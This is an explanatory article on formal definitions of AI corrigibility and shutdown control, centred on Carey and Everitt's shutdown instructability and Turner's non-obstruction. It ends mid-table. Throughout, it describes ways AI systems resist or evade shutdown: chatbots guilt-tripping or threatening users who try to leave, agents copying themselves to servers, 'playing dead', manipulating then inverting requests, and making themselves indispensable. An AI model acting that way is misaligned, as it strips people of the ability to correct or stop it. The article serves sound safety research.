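# Formal definitions of human control that require corrections to take effect

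## Why is a working off switch not enough for human control?

Corrigibility is the property of an AI system that accepts, and does not undermine, correction or shutdown by the people responsible for it. The person or group whose corrections the system should accept is its principal. The idea comes from AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm. It matters because people who design a complicated system will probably make mistakes in its goals, so they need to be able to stop it and fix it later.

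Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave the property an informal definition. An agent, meaning a system that chooses actions in pursuit of some goal, has to meet at least four criteria:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least tells the programmers about the fault.
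- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself or builds new subsystems, so it creates other agents only if those agents are corrigible too.

The words "at least" leave the list open, so an agent could meet all four and still resist correction in a way nobody had thought of. Soares and colleagues also listed five narrower requirements for an agent with a shutdown button, and knew of no design that met them all. Their work is still the usual starting point. Nayebi (2026) takes the definition of corrigibility from those five requirements, and *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) argues that earlier proposals satisfy them only partially and so offers a new design.

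Only the demand for tolerance concerns the moment when somebody presses the switch. For a simple machine, no other moment matters, and Soares and colleagues grant that it is easy to program a simple agent to stop at the press of a button. The problem arises when an agent is capable enough to consider other options, such as disabling the shutdown code, talking the programmers out of pressing the button, or building a second agent that has no button.

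Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, use an example to show why an agent would take such options. They imagine a future, highly competent chatbot that is rewarded in training for the time a person spends talking to it. The conversation leaves some people better off and others worse off. The user can ask the bot to shut down at any point.

Suppose the bot picks whichever reply brings the most conversation on average. If a plain goodbye has a 10% chance of leading to another twenty minutes, it adds two minutes on average. If a plea to stay has a 50% chance, it adds ten, so the bot pleads, even though nobody gave it a dislike of the off switch. Soares and colleagues argue that, for almost any goal, an agent usually achieves more of the goal by staying on and so has an incentive to prevent its shutdown.

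### Four failures with the switch intact

The chatbot can escape its user's control in at least four ways while the stop button stays on the screen in perfect working order.

An AI system can talk the user out of pressing the off switch. Companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, already do a mild version of this when users say goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model play the user in 1,200 short conversations with six popular apps and say goodbye after four exchanges. Across five of the apps, they coded 37.4% of the replies as manipulative. In these replies, the bot made the user feel guilty, hinted at a secret, or wrote that it was grabbing the user's arm. The sixth, a wellness app, produced no such replies, so chatbots do not have to behave this way.

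De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 adults chat with a bot for fifteen minutes and say goodbye. After the bot replied, a prominent "End Conversation" button appeared. People who got a polite farewell stayed for another 16 seconds on average, while those told that the bot wanted "to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds. Curiosity accounted for part of the difference, but the analysis detected no contribution from enjoyment. Given those averages, a bot scored on conversation length would choose the teaser.

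People in the experiment stayed only eighty seconds longer, which does not show that a chatbot can keep someone who badly wants to leave. But they had known the bot for just fifteen minutes, and longer relationships may be harder to end. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed sixteen young adults who had dated AI companions. When one woman wanted to break up, her companion, which another user had based on a mentally ill character from a book, threatened suicide. The threat frightened her, but she did end the relationship. Interviews with sixteen volunteers cannot show how common such threats are.

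Carey and Everitt's chatbot can also end the conversation as asked but open a new chat window to continue it, so the user is still talking to the bot. More capable agents could do this on a larger scale by handing their work to a copy or a successor before anyone tries to shut them down. This is why Soares and colleagues extend their criteria to new subsystems. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), a more recent design proposal, argues that a corrigible agent is of little value if it replaces itself with a more capable one that isn't corrigible. Carey and Everitt therefore count a system as shut down only when any agents it created have shut down too.

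There is little everyday evidence of this failure. The closest example in Chen and Hiniker's interviews is a companion app that sent notifications to a participant's phone while she was visiting her boyfriend, asking why she was with somebody else. The app contacted her when she wasn't using it, but she had not shut anything off.

Dependence is harder to see because it can develop even when the bot is honest with the user and would stop as soon as she asked. The bot may gradually become her only company, or her business may come to run on it. Stopping would then hurt her more than continuing, so she sensibly never asks. Carey and Everitt describe this as the agent making itself indispensable. This case isn't explicitly mentioned in any of the four criteria from 2015.

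People's dependence on an AI system can make the system hard to correct, whether or not anything planned that dependence. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users and replaced it with GPT-5. Users protested, and within days the company restored GPT-4o as an option. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 posts from the protest, which came from only 381 accounts, and found emotional attachment to the model in about 27% of the posts and practical dependence on it in about 13%. In January 2026, when 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, OpenAI (2026) set 13 February as the date for retiring it from ChatGPT. The company had a working off switch, but the attachment of a small minority helped to keep the model available for another six months. Neither source suggests that GPT-4o did anything to bring this about.

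In the last failure, a bot ignores the user's request and does what it thinks is best, guessing from earlier conversations whether the user is better off talking or stopping. Carey and Everitt describe an extreme version, which they call manipulate-invert, where the bot first manipulates the user's request and then does the opposite. It still shuts down whenever it should, because it has correctly worked out what the user values.

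The results are fine as long as the machine correctly guesses what the user wants, but people want an off switch for when it guesses wrong. About 3% of the manipulative replies that De Freitas and colleagues collected from companion apps carried on as though the user had not said goodbye. These replies disregarded the user's request, and they are no evidence that the apps had correctly inferred what the user really wanted.

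Soares and colleagues think it is a mistake for programmers to penalise each trick as they discover it. If an agent gains by changing its programmers' minds and is penalised for "deception", it has a reason to search for ways of changing their minds that the penalty's definition misses. Soares and colleagues would rather have an agent that never searches for them. One attempt at this, utility indifference, compensates the agent for whatever it would lose by shutting down. A formal definition of control carries the same risk if programmers give it to an agent as a list of prohibitions. It is more useful as a standard for judging designs, which requires it to state what should be true of the agent and the human, including in situations that have not come up.

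### The terms in the definitions

A **policy** is a rule for what an agent does in every situation it may face. "If the user says goodbye, say goodbye and close the chat" is one line of a chatbot's policy. The policy also covers situations that never arise, and some of the worst behaviour may be in those parts of it.

**Expected utility** is the average value of the possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) sets out, the theory needs one function that assigns numbers to consequences and another that assigns probabilities. The bot's two minutes and ten minutes were expected utilities on the bot's own scale. Carey and Everitt's definitions use the human's scale instead, with zero as a neutral level. Say that further conversation is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1 to the user,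 and that shutdown is worth 0. A bot that never stops gives the user

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-1) = 0.$$

A bot that leaves the user's judgement alone and stops on request gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0) = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

because the users who would lose by continuing ask it to stop. One half is also the value that Carey and Everitt report for the well-behaved policy in their example.

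A **causal model** is a set of variables and a rule for how each one depends on the others. In the chatbot's case, what the bot says affects whether the user asks it to stop, the request affects the bot's response, the response affects whether the chat actually ends, and the ending affects how the user fares. Besides describing which things tend to occur together, such a model can be used to predict the effects of interventions and determine what would have happened otherwise, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*.

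An **intervention**, written do(X = x), sets the variable X to the value x, regardless of what would normally cause it. Hammond, Everitt and colleagues use a garden sprinkler as an example in an introduction to causal models for AI safety. Switching the sprinkler on today changes how green the grass is tomorrow, but making the grass green tomorrow doesn't affect the sprinkler today. If H is the user's request and H = 0 means "shut down", then do(H = 0) means the user asks the chatbot to stop, no matter what it said beforehand.

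A bot could be so persuasive that nobody ever asks it to stop. Its record would contain no ignored requests, so an auditor who looked only at the record would find nothing wrong. To learn whether the bot obeys, the auditor would have to issue a stop request themselves.

A **counterfactual** is a statement about what would have happened had something been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the standard form as "If event c had not occurred, event e would not have occurred". Suppose a user asked a chatbot to stop and the chat ended. The counterfactual question is whether the chat would have ended if she had not asked.

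Hammond and colleagues answer questions of this kind in three steps. They update their beliefs about the background conditions based on what actually happened, change the one variable by intervention, and work out the result with the background held fixed. If the server was due to close at that minute anyway, the user's request changed nothing. The counterfactual is about this user on this night, whereas an intervention concerns the general effect of setting the request.

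### Motives, behaviour and the human's part

Some definitions of control depend on an AI's motives. Soares and colleagues partly define corrigibility this way, requiring that an agent not *attempt* to manipulate anybody. Making this requirement exact would take a formal theory of intention, and applying it would take a way to detect intentions in a machine. The companion apps show why this is difficult. A message like "You're leaving already?" might come from a designer's instruction, from training that rewards long sessions, or from imitation of how people talk, and the user may stay longer in every case.

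Carey and Everitt define control by the agent's behaviour, meaning its policy and the policy's consequences. They argue that this definition is easier to test, because the tester doesn't need access to the agent's internals or have to assume that it maximises utility. This helps, but a test covers only a few of the situations that a policy covers, so a bot that stops when asked in a thousand trial conversations may follow a different rule in a conversation outside the trial.

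A definition can also cover the joint behaviour of the AI and the human. Shutdown instructability, which Carey and Everitt propose, explicitly does this, because an obedient bot is little help to a user who never asks it to stop when she should. For example, a bot might give an honest warning every hour about how the conversation is affecting its user. One user reads the warnings and stops in time, and another clicks past them. The first user is in control and the second may not be, even though the bot's software and policy are the same for both. A company using such a definition could not certify the bot once for everybody and would have to say which users and circumstances the certificate covers.

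Most formal definitions of human control describe behaviour, either the AI's alone or the AI's and the human's together. The AI's motives are hard to leave out mainly when a definition has to distinguish manipulation from honest advice.

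## When does obeying a stop request guarantee a good outcome?

An AI system that stops whenever its user asks can still harm her. She may ask too late or never, and by the time she asks, stopping may hurt her more than continuing. Carey and Everitt found two other conditions that, together with obedience, guarantee that the human's outcome is no worse than neutral on average. They call the three conditions together shutdown instructability.

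The guarantee has a short proof, but a system can meet its conditions while behaving in ways that few people would describe as being under human control. Two of the conditions also depend on what is really good for the human, which the system's builders don't know exactly.

### The shutdown problem

Carey and Everitt state their conditions inside a small causal model, the shutdown problem. It has five main variables, in this order:

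$$D_1 \dashrightarrow H \dashrightarrow D_2 \dashrightarrow S \dashrightarrow U$$

- $D_1$ is the AI's first decision, which covers whatever it does before the human makes a request.
- $H$ is the human's request. $H = 0$ means "shut down" and $H = 1$ means "carry on".
- $D_2$ is the AI's second decision, its response to the request.
- $S$ records whether the system has shut down, including any agents it created. $S = 0$ means that all of them have.
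- $U$ is the human's utility.

The dashed arrows mean that each variable can affect the next, directly or through other variables. A particular case usually has more variables, such as whether the user enjoys talking to the chatbot. The AI's policy $\pi$ determines $D_1$ and $D_2$. The request depends on how this human behaves, given what they know.

The off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, is an earlier and narrower model than the shutdown problem. Its key insight, according to *The Oversight Game* (2025), is that an agent permits shutdown only if it is unsure of its own utility function and treats the human's action as evidence about it. The human in the off-switch game is also rational, or nearly so. The shutdown problem assumes nothing about why the AI acts as it does, and its human can be tired, misinformed or bad at deciding. A definition of control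 in the shutdown problem therefore has to include a condition on the human's requests.

The human makes only one yes-or-no request. Carey and Everitt treat a longer interaction as a series of snapshots. In each, $D_2$ is the AI's current decision and $D_1$ is everything it did earlier. They think this simple case is probably the key to the general one, because a system that has shut down is unlikely to resist further corrections.

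$D_2$ and $S$ are separate variables because a program's decision to stop usually, but not always, shuts the system down. Suppose a trading program copies itself to three rented servers in the morning, and at noon its owner tells it to stop. The original program exits at once, so its response at $D_2$ is obedient, but the system has not shut down because the three copies are still trading. A model with a single variable for "the AI obeyed" could not represent this case. Separate variables also cover the opposite case, in which somebody unplugs a robot and so makes $S = 0$ whatever the robot decided.

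Including the copies in $S$ makes the definition strict, but someone still has to check whether $S = 0$. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, study whether an agent that accepts shutdown in one setting will also accept it in a similar one. They too can count an agent as safely shut down only if it left no remote subagents behind, but they warn that this may be difficult to measure. They also describe agents that "play dead" by entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but that they can leave. An auditor who checked only a status light would mistake this state for shutdown.

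Carey and Everitt note that abruptly switching off some systems, such as an AI that runs an electricity network, may be dangerous. Ideally, they write, shutdown means that the system stops influencing the world and responsibly hands control back to the user. Designers therefore have to decide what counts as $S = 0$.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

**Obedience** means that the system certainly shuts down if the human asks:

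$$P^{\pi}(S = 0 \mid \mathrm{do}(H = 0)) = 1$$

This formula excludes the chatbot that opens a new window after the user says goodbye, the program whose copies keep trading after a stop request, and the bot that overrides a request because it estimates that complying would be against the user's interests. Because the formula contains an intervention, it also covers requests that this human would never have made unprompted.

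**Vigilance** concerns the human, who has to ask when it matters. Let $I$ stand for the information on which the human bases the request, and $U_{S=0}$ for the utility the human would get if the system shut down, with everything before that point left as it was. The human is vigilant if

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U \mid I] < \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0} \mid I] \implies H = 0.$$

The human is vigilant if she asks for shutdown whenever she can expect to do worse under the AI's policy than under a shutdown. The AI *ensures* vigilance if this holds with probability 1. A chatbot that talks a user out of requesting a shutdown she needs fails this condition, even if it would have obeyed the request.

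The expectations in the formula use the AI's actual policy, including what it will do later, but only the information the human actually has. So a human can be vigilant without knowing everything. Someone who knows nothing can be vigilant by always asking for shutdown, and with better information they can ask less often and still be vigilant.

An AI that makes itself indispensable can satisfy both conditions and still avoid shutdown. Suppose an AI takes over a small firm's accounts and reorganises them so that nobody else can read them. Keeping the AI now leaves the firm at −4, where 0 is neutral, and shutting it down would leave the firm at −5. Under the formula, a vigilant owner compares carrying on with stopping, so he doesn't ask for shutdown. He is free to ask, and the AI would stop if he did, but either choice leaves the firm worse off than neutral.

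**Caution** closes this loophole:

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0}] \geq 0$$

Caution requires that shutting the system down leave the human, on average, no worse off than neutral. The firm's AI fails this requirement because its shutdown value is −5. The quantity $U_{S=0}$ changes only the shutdown and leaves the effects of $D_1$ in place, so the accounts stay unreadable and the value includes that damage. Caution therefore limits what an AI can do to its user before any request comes. It also counts against an AI that has arranged for something terrible to happen when it shuts down, which would otherwise be an effective threat.

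The three conditions cover much of the informal definition from 2015. Obedience matches the demand that an agent tolerate shutdown. The requirement that the request take effect all the way to $S$ corresponds to keeping safety measures working and ensuring that new agents are also correctable. The conditions match the ban on manipulation least well.

### The chatbot, worked through

In Carey and Everitt's running example, the bot's first decision is whether to manipulate the user ($M = 1$) or not ($M = 0$). The user's values $L$ are a fair coin flip, where $L = 1$ means that more conversation is good for her and $L = 0$ means that it is bad. The bot's second decision, $O$, settles whether the chat continues. The rest follows from three equations:

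$$H = M \oplus L, \qquad S = O, \qquad U = S(2L - 1)$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means that the user asks for what is good for her unless the bot manipulates her, in which case she asks for the reverse. Continuing is worth +1 or −1 to her, depending on her values, and stopping is always worth 0, so every policy in this example is cautious.

The bot in the example can combine its two decisions in several ways, and the equations give the result for each:

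| What the bot does | Obedient? | User vigilant? | User's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't manipulate, obeys | Yes | Yes | 1/2 |
| Manipulates, obeys | Yes | No | −1/2 |
| Doesn't manipulate, never stops | No | Yes | 0 |
| Manipulates, does the opposite of the request | No | Yes | 1/2 |

The well-behaved bot in the top row again gets 1/2. The bot that manipulates users and then obeys them does worst in the table, because users who would have gained from talking now ask it to stop, and it does, while users who lose by talking ask it to continue. Obedience alone therefore doesn't guarantee a good outcome, since an obedient bot can do worse than one that ignores every stop request.

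The manipulate-invert policy, in the bottom row, gets a "yes" for vigilance even though the bot has scrambled every request. The formula for vigilance requires a stop request only where the user would otherwise do worse than under shutdown, and that never happens here because the bot stops for exactly the users who need it to. The policy fails on obedience because the bot carries on if somebody sets the request to "shut down" by intervention.

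Shutdown instructability therefore guarantees a good result, but it is not the only way to get one. Carey and Everitt call a policy like the last one shutdown aligned, meaning it shuts down whenever it should, for whatever reason.

### Why the three conditions are enough

Carey and Everitt call a policy beneficial if the human's expected utility is at least zero. Their Proposition 6 states that every shutdown instructable policy is beneficial. The argument goes like this:

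1. Take any information $I$ that the human might really have, and suppose that the human can then expect to do worse under the AI's policy than under a shutdown.
2. A vigilant human who has this information asks for shutdown.
3. An obedient system then shuts down.
4. The human therefore gets exactly the shutdown utility, and no less. This contradicts the supposition, so for every $I$ we have $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U \mid I] \geq \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0} \mid I]$.
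5. Averaging over everything the human might know gives $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U] \geq \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0}]$.
6. By caution, the right-hand side is at least 0, so $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U] \geq 0$.

Steps 3 and 5 each rely on a small unstated assumption. Obedience is defined for requests set by intervention, while in step 3 the human asks of their own accord. The step still holds because setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing. Step 5 holds because the human's information comes before the AI's response, so a shutdown can't change what the human knew when deciding. The published proof uses the same reasoning, but sorts the human's possible information into two groups and adds up the utility in each.

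The proof uses caution only in its last line. Without caution, it still shows that the human does at least as well as they would by shutting the system down. For the firm with the unreadable accounts, this guarantees only an outcome of at least −5, because shutdown itself is worth −5.

The proof also doesn't need obedience in full strength. Step 3 concerns only requests that the human actually makes, so it is enough that the system never ignores one of those:

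$$P^{\pi}(S \neq 0, H = 0) = 0$$

Carey and Everitt call a policy *weakly* shutdown instructable if it satisfies this condition along with ensured vigilance and caution. A chatbot with no stop function could meet this weaker definition if all its users benefit from every conversation and so never ask it to stop, but it would not satisfy full obedience.

The missing stop function does the users no harm as long as they stay as they are, but it matters if one of them changes her mind. Carey and Everitt's Theorem 14 gives the exact connection between full obedience and changes of mind.

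Gunter and colleagues use a weaker notion of safety than either version. In their simplest case, an agent counts as safe if it eventually reaches a shutdown state. They point out that an agent could count as safe even if it resists for a while, or improperly influences the decision to shut it down, provided it shuts down later. Obedience and vigilance exclude those cases. They wanted the weaker notion because it is easier to transfer from one environment to another.

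### What the definition lets through

A vigilant human may ask for shutdown more often than necessary, so someone who always stops the system as soon as it starts still counts as vigilant. If the system obeys and is cautious, its policy meets the requirements, and the human gets the shutdown utility every time. The proposition guarantees only that the human's utility won't fall below zero, which can be true even if the machine never does any work. Gunter and colleagues similarly describe agents designed to seek their own shutdown as fairly safe but not very useful.

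The five narrower requirements from 2015 are stricter on this point. As *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* restates them, an agent must not try to cause its own shutdown, and it must pursue its normal goal when nobody has asked it to stop. Shutdown instructability requires neither, so an AI can satisfy it even if it frightens its user into pressing the shutdown button immediately.

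It isn't obvious that a definition should forbid an AI from ever encouraging its own shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops that prohibition from his formulation because he doesn't assume that encouraging shutdown is undesirable when the agent's actions would lead to catastrophe. Ensuring vigilance can require such encouragement, because the human may not request a stop without an honest warning.

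Carey and Everitt's definition requires obedience without exception. Thorstad argues that different shutdown behaviour may be desirable in different circumstances, and asks for obedience only in specified ones, such as when an AI's actions would lead to human extinction or something comparably bad. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because shutdown instructability is always relative to a particular shutdown problem. Someone who shares Thorstad's view could therefore require it only in models of the dangerous cases. Carey and Everitt also accept that some users make harmful requests and that designers must sometimes limit the user's control.

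Carey and Everitt imagine an AI that cures cancer but also manipulates the human into giving it more computing power. Suppose the human values the cure at 100 and the loss of control over the computers at −10. Letting the AI continue is then worth 90 and stopping it is worth 0, so a fully informed, vigilant human has no reason to ask for a stop, and all three conditions hold despite the manipulation.

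The human in this example has only one switch, so they must accept or refuse the cure and the manipulation together. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that an instructable agent can still influence a person's mood, preferences or instructions about anything other than shutdown, as long as it does enough good to make up for it. It could even manipulate the person into being vigilant. This allows more manipulation from an AI that can do more good, which seems backwards if the more capable system is also the more dangerous one.

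**Silence about occasional harm.** Carey and Everitt say that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance cannot avoid shutdown by threats, deception or withholding information. This is true if the agent hides something that makes continuing worse than stopping on average, given what the human knows, but it is not true of every concealment.

Suppose a bot benefits eight users in ten by 1 and harms the other two by 2, while stopping is worth 0 to all of them. The bot can tell who is being harmed. If it warns those users, they stop, and the average is 0.8. If it stays silent, no user can tell which group she is in, so each can expect

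$$0.8(1) + 0.2(-2) = 0.4$$

from carrying on. This is better than 0, so vigilance doesn't require anybody to ask for a stop. The silent bot is obedient and cautious, its users are vigilant by the formula, and it has halved their average benefit while two in ten of them come to harm. Vigilance requires the human to act sensibly on the information they have, but it doesn't require the AI to provide more.

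Carey and Everitt's formula for caution requires only that shutdown be harmless on average, across everything that might happen. It is therefore weaker than their description of a cautious agent as one that can always be shut down without loss, and weaker than Gunter and colleagues' paraphrase, that shutdown is never harmful.

The following example is also invented and does not come from Carey and Everitt. An AI may lead to one of two states, and the human can see which one has come about:

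| State | Probability | Human's utility if the AI stops | Human's utility if it carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | +1 | +1 |
| B | 0.1 | −5 | −4 |

The AI stops whenever the human asks, so it is obedient. In state A the two options are equally good, and in state B carrying on is better, so a vigilant human never needs to ask. The average value of shutdown is

$$0.9(1) + 0.1(-5) = 0.4,$$

so the AI is cautious. The policy is shutdown instructable, and as Proposition 6 promises, the human's expected utility is positive:

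$$0.9(1) + 0.1(-4) = 0.5.$$

Yet in state B, the human has only bad choices, like the firm with the unreadable accounts. An AI could leave one user in ten in that position and still pass, because the other nine raise the average.

One repair is to require caution for each piece of information the human might have, so that $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0} \mid I] \geq 0$ for every $I$. The AI in the example fails this requirement, because the shutdown value in state B is −5. With this requirement, steps 1 to 4 of the proof also give the stronger result that the human can expect at least 0 whatever they learn.

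But the repaired condition is too strict for some honest systems. An AI that helps a rescue team after an earthquake will often face situations where people suffer whether or not it stops, so it would fail the condition even though it didn't cause the suffering. Neither version of caution distinguishes bad situations the AI created from those that already existed. Doing so would require comparing the outcome with what would have happened without the AI, rather than with a fixed baseline of zero.

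The choice of zero matters too. Carey and Everitt say it can stand for whatever level of utility one requires, since adding a constant to every utility moves the level up or down. This is mathematically valid, but whoever sets the level also decides how much dependence is acceptable. If the required level in the example were 0.5 instead of 0, the AI would fail caution because its average is only 0.4.

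### A standard that refers to the human's true values

The definitions of vigilance and caution both include $U$, the human's true utility. Carey and Everitt point out the difficulty this creates. To build an AI that satisfies the conditions by calculating them directly, designers would have to give it $U$. But if they had $U$, they could build an AI that simply maximises it, and stop requests would be unnecessary or at least much less useful. Relying on $U$ therefore looks circular, because a correctable system was meant to protect people when its designers have got the utility function wrong.

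Carey and Everitt reply that the definition is still useful as a target. Several existing methods aim at something like vigilance or caution without full knowledge of what the human values, and the definition specifies what they would have to achieve for the human to be safe. For vigilance, they suggest that AI advisers could debate a plan's merits in front of the human, developers could train an agent to spell out the consequences of its plans, and tools for inspecting a model's internals could help detect lies. For caution, they point to training penalties that favour small or reversible effects.

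The reply succeeds as a defence of the definition, since a definition of health isn't circular just because doctors can't cure every disease. But it doesn't give designers a way to check that a system meets the definition, and the three conditions differ a good deal in how easy they are to check. Obedience is defined without reference to the human's values, so a tester can issue stop requests and look for surviving processes without a theory of what is good for the user. The difficulty is defining shutdown for a complicated system, and Carey and Everitt note that this question has received little attention.

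Vigilance depends on the human's values, but on less than the full utility function. To check whether a particular human was vigilant under a particular policy, one needs to know only whether carrying on was worse than stopping, given what the human knew, and not by how much or how either option ranks against other things the AI might have done. A person can often make that judgement about a chatbot without being able to write down everything she values. Checking caution requires somewhat more information, because caution involves an average and therefore depends on how bad the bad cases are. The circularity is most serious for designers who want an AI to *choose* a policy that meets the conditions, because they need such judgements about every policy it might consider.

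The definition also demands certainty. Carey and Everitt expect some existing methods to fall short because an AI must ensure vigilance with probability 1, and they leave open when a method might come close enough. The proof gives a rough idea of what "close enough" would involve. Suppose the human or the system fails in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases, and each failure leaves the human at most $K$ worse off than a shutdown would have. The guarantee then weakens to

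$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U] \geq \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0}] - \varepsilon K.$$

A lapse rate of one in a thousand is tolerable if each lapse does 10 units of damage, since the guarantee drops by only 0.01. If a lapse can do 100,000 units of damage, the guarantee drops by 100 and is probably worthless. So a low failure rate is reassuring only if there is also a limit on the damage, and for the most capable systems that limit is the hardest thing to establish.

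*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* repeats the objection that Carey and Everitt's framework is hard to use in practice because it assumes access to an explicit human utility baseline. The paper also proves that correctability and benefit are logically independent, since an agent can accept every correction and leave the human worse off, or help the human while ignoring corrections. It then uses Proposition 6 to show that its own design benefits the human. The design ensures obedience, but vigilance and caution are assumptions about the overseer and the situation. The proof therefore applies only to an overseer who already asks for shutdown whenever they should.

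How to get such an overseer is mostly an open problem. In *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) writes that the field still needs a theory of how to ensure that overseers are vigilant, and in particular of how to give an AI system an incentive to tell its overseer everything they need to know.

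## Would the human still be in control after a change of mind?

Under both vigilance and caution, an AI is judged by its user's current values. But people change their minds, and the AI's designers may have been wrong about what a user valued to begin with. Carey and Everitt therefore suggest testing whether a user is in control by asking whether the AI would still obey her if she changed her mind.

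The idea comes from Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who in 2020 proposed a condition called non-obstruction. An AI is non-obstructive if turning it on would leave the human no worse off, whichever of a stated set of goals they had. Turner argued that this is what people really want when they ask for a correctable AI. Nobody can write down exactly what they want, so an AI should produce acceptable results for many of the goals they might have.

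### Comparing the AI on with the AI off

Turner treats the human and the AI as players in a game that ends in one of several outcomes. A goal $P$ gives each outcome a number, its payoff. The human has a plan for each goal, $\mathrm{pol}(P)$, which is what this particular person would do if $P$ were their goal. The AI has a single policy $\pi$. It is non-obstructive for a set of goals $\mathcal{G}$ if

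$$V_P^{\mathrm{pol}(P)}(\text{on} \mid \pi) \;\geq\; V_P^{\mathrm{pol}(P)}(\text{off} \mid \pi) \quad \text{for every } P \in \mathcal{G}.$$

Each side is the human's expected payoff for goal $P$ when they follow their plan for $P$. The left side assumes the AI is turned on, and the right side assumes it stays off.

In Turner's example, the human first decides whether to turn the AI on. If she leaves it off, she chooses between donuts and dogs. If she turns it on, the AI chooses pancakes, donuts or dogs, and the game ends. Only the AI can get pancakes. The payoffs below are invented, with 2 for the human's favourite outcome, 1 for the next and 0 for the last:

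| The human's order of preference | AI off | AI picks pancakes | AI picks donuts | AI picks dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancakes, donuts, dogs | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Donuts, dogs, pancakes | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Dogs, donuts, pancakes | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Whatever the AI picks, at least one of these people would have done better to leave the AI off. Pancakes are bad for anyone who prefers donuts or dogs, donuts are bad for the dog lover, and dogs are bad for the other two people.

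The AI fails because it has the same policy whatever the human wants, so everybody gets the same outcome once it is on. With the AI off, the dog lover gets a dog and the donut lover gets donuts. To do as well for both of them, the AI has to let the outcome depend on the human's goal, and in this game only the human's own choices depend on that goal.

Suppose the AI could also hand the human the full menu. All three people would then get 2, and the AI would pass. It would still have one fixed policy, but "ask her, then serve what she picks" leaves the choice to her.

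This conclusion depends on which goals are in the set. If pancakes were the best choice under every goal in it, the AI could serve them without asking and nobody would be worse off. An AI might also find clues to a person's goal in her earlier behaviour and act on them without asking. Turner thinks a person is far more likely than an AI to act correctly on that person's goals, because the AI has no direct access to them.

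An AI can also be non-obstructive without accepting any correction. Turner imagines one that hides, replaces the small amount of energy it has used, and eventually destroys itself. It leaves nobody worse off, even though people could not have corrected it. Turner does not consider this an objection, because he sees correctability as a practical means to non-obstruction. It would be hard to know in advance that an AI is harmless for a wide range of goals, so it is prudent to build one that people can correct.

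### Problems with the comparison

Whether an AI counts as non-obstructive depends on what would happen if it were off. If a hostile AI is about to wipe out humanity, a second AI that kills everybody first counts as non-obstructive, because it leaves people no worse off than they would have been. Turner also describes the reverse case, in which activating a friendly AI sets off a nuclear bomb through a freak chain of events. That AI counts as obstructive. He attributes both results to the definition being about an AI's actual effects rather than its intentions.

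An AI may act too fast for anyone to correct it, even if it never resists or manipulates anyone. This is a bigger problem for correctability than for non-obstruction. A definition that required only that the AI accept corrections would miss the damage, while Turner's comparison includes it because people end up worse off with the AI on than off.

Somebody also has to choose which goals to test. Every AI obstructs the goal that nobody ever turns on an AI, so Turner leaves out goals he considers silly. Most people would want an AI to obstruct a torturer, so a good AI should fail the test for some goals. The time period matters too. Turner suggests counting payoffs over about a year, before other powerful AI systems change the world for unrelated reasons.

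The comparison depends on the human's abilities through $\mathrm{pol}(P)$. Turner gives the example of an AI that turns everything it can into paperclips. It would ruin almost any plan an ordinary person might have, but it might hardly hinder someone far more intelligent than the AI. An AI could therefore begin to obstruct its user as it became more intelligent than them, even if what the user wanted stayed the same. Nobody can write down the full function $\mathrm{pol}$ for a real person, and Turner offers the definition as a way to think about designs, not as instructions for building one.

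### Stopping at the right moment without listening

Shutdown instructability requires constant supervision, which is impractical for some jobs. An AI that worked out for itself when to stop would need less of it. Carey and Everitt call a policy **shutdown aligned** if, for any information $I$ that the human might have when deciding what to request,

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U \mid I] < \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0} \mid I] \implies P^{\pi}(S = 0 \mid I) = 1.$$

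The formula for vigilance has the same left-hand side, but it requires the human to ask for shutdown, whereas this one requires the system to shut down and doesn't mention a request.

Equivalently, a policy is shutdown aligned exactly when the human can expect to do at least as well as under a shutdown, whatever she knows. If the system is certain to stop, she gets exactly the shutdown utility and can't be doing worse than under a shutdown, so the left-hand side of the condition is never true of a shutdown aligned policy. Every shutdown instructable policy is shutdown aligned, and any shutdown aligned policy that is also cautious is beneficial, by the same averaging argument that proves the benefit of shutdown instructability.

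The manipulate-invert chatbot shows how little such an AI needs to listen. Its manipulation reverses the user's request, so $H = 1 - L$, and doing the opposite of what she asks reverses it back:

$$S = 1 - H = 1 - (1 - L) = L.$$

The chat continues exactly when continuing is good for her ($L = 1$), even though the bot disobeys every request she makes.

Now suppose that she comes to care only about being obeyed. She gets +1 if the bot does what she asks and −1 if it doesn't. She makes the same requests as before, and the bot keeps the same policy:

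| Before the change, talking was | She asks the bot to | The bot | Her utility before the change | Her utility after it | After it, if the bot were shut down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
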